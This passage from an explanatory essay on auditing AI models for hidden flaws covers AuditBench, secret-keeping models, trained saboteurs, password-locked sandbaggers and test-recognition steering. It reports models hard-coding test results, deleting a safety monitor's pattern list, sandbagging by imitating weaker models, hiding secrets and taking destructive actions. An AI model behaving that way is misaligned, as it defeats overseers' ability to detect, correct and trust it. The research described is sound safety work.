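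Extra information can waste the investigator's time. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads. The agent also failed to follow up a good clue about a model that cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools, so the figures depend on both the tool and this particular agent.

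How the researchers trained a flaw into a model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned the flaw from documents describing it and were trained less strongly to conceal it. It was 22.2% for models that learned the flaw from example conversations and were trained more strongly to conceal it. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has picked up a flaw by accident.

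### Secrets and saboteurs

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of access on a narrower task. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. For instance, one model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. A weaker model then had to guess the secret.

Starting the model's answer for it, for example with "My secret is:", let the weaker model guess the secret correctly over 90% of the time in two of the three settings. White-box tools also helped, but less. One of them, the logit lens, converts activity in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model refused to state the user's gender while its middle layers pointed strongly to "female".

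Such tools can fail when a model refuses a direct question without using the secret, because its activity may then contain no trace of the secret. Auditors do better if they give the model a task that requires the secret.

Cywiński and colleagues also found that the way test models are trained can make white-box tools look better than they are. For an earlier draft, they trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to the secret. This left a bias towards the secret throughout the models' activity, so the tools did unrealistically well on one of them. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed the advantage. The *AuditBench* models may have a milder form of this problem, since their training was also narrow.

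Some flaws are easy to find without looking inside the model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide it. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and two harmless ones. A researcher who didn't know which models were harmless sorted all five correctly within two hours.

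The automated tester alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but its summaries left them out. Those transcripts also barely changed the average scores, because even the harmless models behaved erratically. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. In one case, a saboteur asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had responded by deleting the list of patterns the monitor was meant to detect. Treutlein and colleagues stress that a saboteur trained to be subtle, or able to recognise an audit, would be harder to catch.

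### What a probe measures

A probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the model's activity by a fixed amount and adds up the results. For example, if the activity consists of two numbers, a and b, the probe might calculate 2a − b and flag an answer when the result is above 1. Researchers choose the multipliers by training on labelled examples, so that deceptive answers mostly score above 1 and honest ones below. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. It takes little enough computation to run on every answer, but it can't distinguish deception from anything else that changes those numbers in the same way.

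Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than probes on practical tasks. The comparison favours probes in one way, because researchers give them labelled examples of what to look for and give sparse autoencoders none. If auditors already have examples of a flaw, a probe is the natural choice. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to be better at suggesting flaws that nobody had thought of. They sometimes suggested such flaws in later audits, as with the model that opposed regulation, but not often enough to raise success rates much in *AuditBench*.

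The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried probes in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The game involved models that deliberately underperform on tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. One team produced five models, two of which did badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two.

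After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two sandbaggers but missed the other, and they wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Outside methods failed because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model. As in Agarwal's argument about tests, someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish between two systems that give the same answers.

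Probes did better, detecting deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the first team had also given its models distracting habits, such as double negatives, which set off false alarms. The auditors didn't know how much to trust the probes because they had no good way to check them on these models.

Further training worked best. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagger's full ability on that test. Some harmless models improved too, so the training removed sandbagging better than it detected it. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Removing sandbagging may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do.

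### Internal evidence about released models

AI companies publish a report called a system card with each major model, and Anthropic's now include evidence from inside the network. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If that is right, better instructions about what is forbidden may not solve the problem. But the claim depends on how researchers interpret the network's activity. A representation of rule-breaking could be active because the model has recognised a risk or simply because the text is about rules.

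For another model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but reports only modest effects on behaviour so far. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that the model had no new concerning alignment properties.

Anthropic has also tried to find out what a model would do if it didn't recognise a test. The general method is called steering. Researchers record the model's activity on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they look like tests, and calculate the average difference. They then subtract some of that difference from the model's activity while it works. This should make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test, and researchers can see whether its behaviour gets worse.

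The table of contents in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists such experiments on several kinds of test, including deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the main result, that suppressing test recognition modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, and had little effect elsewhere.

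Anthropic gives two explanations. The model may behave better in tests than in real use, in which case the tests underestimate the risk of misuse. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would also wonder this about requests from real criminals. The two explanations predict different behaviour on real requests, and Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

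The small effect is reassuring only if the suppression worked. Mowshowitz notes that it made the model mention tests less often but had less effect on whether the model recognised them without saying so. Steering can also have side effects, as when the *AuditBench* models confessed to things they hadn't done. So a change in behaviour might come from disturbing the model's internal activity rather than from removing its belief that it was being tested.

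These are Anthropic's accounts of its own products. Outside researchers can't repeat the analyses without the weights, and the company chooses which experiments to publish.

### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding thoughts that a model could put into words but hasn't. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern makes "France" more likely in most contexts, the lens links that pattern to France, even in a conversation where the model never mentions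 the country.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. Anthropic reports that the model uses them for deliberate reasoning. For example, once France is active there, the model can work out its capital, currency or continent. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a few mental contents become available to many processes at once. But Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that the result doesn't show that a model has experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains comments from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who developed that theory.

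The lens could give an auditor leads. If "reward model" became active in the J-space whenever a model recommended a film, the auditor would have a good reason to investigate, regardless of any motives stated in the model's output.

However, most of what a language model does happens outside the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. A harmful habit as automatic as grammar might therefore not show up in the J-space. An elaborate plan to deceive is more likely to pass through it, because such a plan requires the kind of reasoning the J-space supports, but nobody has shown that it always would.

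### What is a clean audit worth?

Suppose developers believe a new model has a 5% chance of having a hidden flaw, and their detector catches 80% of flawed models. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be flawed, and the detector would catch 40 and miss 10. If it never raised a false alarm, it would clear the 950 sound models and the 10 it missed, so a cleared model would have a 10 in 960 chance of being flawed, or about 1%.

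In general, if p is the initial probability of a flaw, s the share of flaws the detector catches and f its rate of false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the detector also flagged 10% of sound models, the probability after a clean result would rise only to 1.2%. But an alarm would be much weaker evidence, since 95 of the 135 flagged models would be sound. Developers under pressure to release a model might start to ignore alarms, and the detector would then provide no protection.

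A fall from 5% to 1% is a large improvement from a tool that offers no proof, but it depends on the detector catching 80% of real flaws. If that rate was measured on planted flaws and the detector catches only 20% of real ones, a clean result lowers the probability only from 5% to 4%. Even when the planted behaviours are the same, changing how researchers plant them can cut success rates by more than half, from 51.3% to 22.2% in *AuditBench*.

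The *AuditBench* figures can't be used directly in the formula either. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and always submitted ten guesses, so it could never report finding nothing. A real auditor also has to decide when to stop looking.

Several detectors can do much better than one if they miss different flaws. If three detectors each catch 80% of flaws independently, only 0.8% of flaws escape all three, and the probability of a remaining flaw after three clean results is about 1 in 2,400. If all three miss the same flaws, that probability stays at 1%, the same as with one detector. Even if only one flaw in ten is of a kind that no detector can catch, the probability can't fall below about 0.5%, however many detectors the developers use.

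*AuditBench* shows how tools can complement each other. Using transcripts from Petri, the investigator recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. It recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 attempts using Petri's transcripts, compared with 60 using chat alone. Petri's overall score was lower than that of chat alone, but auditors who used both methods separately would find more than with either one.

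Overlap is likely when the same company builds the model and the tools that check it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of another Anthropic report, argues that the report's automated evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Research on auditing has a similar weakness, since Marks is an author of all the auditing studies described above except the forum post, and three of them rely mainly on flaws planted in Llama 3.3 70B.

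The calculation also changes if developers use the detector during training. Suppose they retrain the 40 models it caught until it no longer flags them. If this removes the flaw from 30 and only hides it in the other 10, the detector now clears all 1,000 models, but 20 are flawed: those 10 and the 10 it missed originally. The probability that a cleared model is flawed has doubled to 2%.

### Amodei's goal, Nanda's turn and the sceptics

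In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. There has been real progress. Teams have found an objective that a model was trained to conceal, Anthropic uses internal evidence before releasing models, and the Jacobian lens gives auditors a new place to look. But no published audit has come close to the goal on difficult cases. On the hardest *AuditBench* models, auditors failed more than three-quarters of the time, and white-box tools made them do slightly worse. Future tools, or investigators more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, may still reach the goal.

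In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned to what he calls pragmatic interpretability. The researchers choose a practical safety problem, try simple methods first and judge a tool by whether it helps, rather than trying to explain as much of a network as possible. The evidence since then mostly supports this approach. Probes and steering are crude compared with a full explanation, but auditors have used them to learn things about sandbagging and test recognition that were hard to find out from outside. Comparing each tool with a simple alternative also shows when the tool fails. In the study of secret-keeping models, which Nanda co-authored, the simple alternative worked better.

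Sceptics argue that developers should invest in outside methods because these find at least as much as interpretability tools. They can cite the secret-keeping models, the overall results of *AuditBench* and the audit that caught three saboteurs from transcripts alone. However, some outside methods, such as writing the user's messages or starting the model's answer for it, require control over the format of the conversation, which public products may not allow.

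The sceptical case is also weaker for models that have learned to pass outside checks. Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers gave the answers a weaker model would give, and questioning the replicated reward-seeking model revealed almost nothing, but the internals of both contained a usable signal. For such models, or ones that recognise tests, an imperfect internal signal may be the only warning developers get before release.
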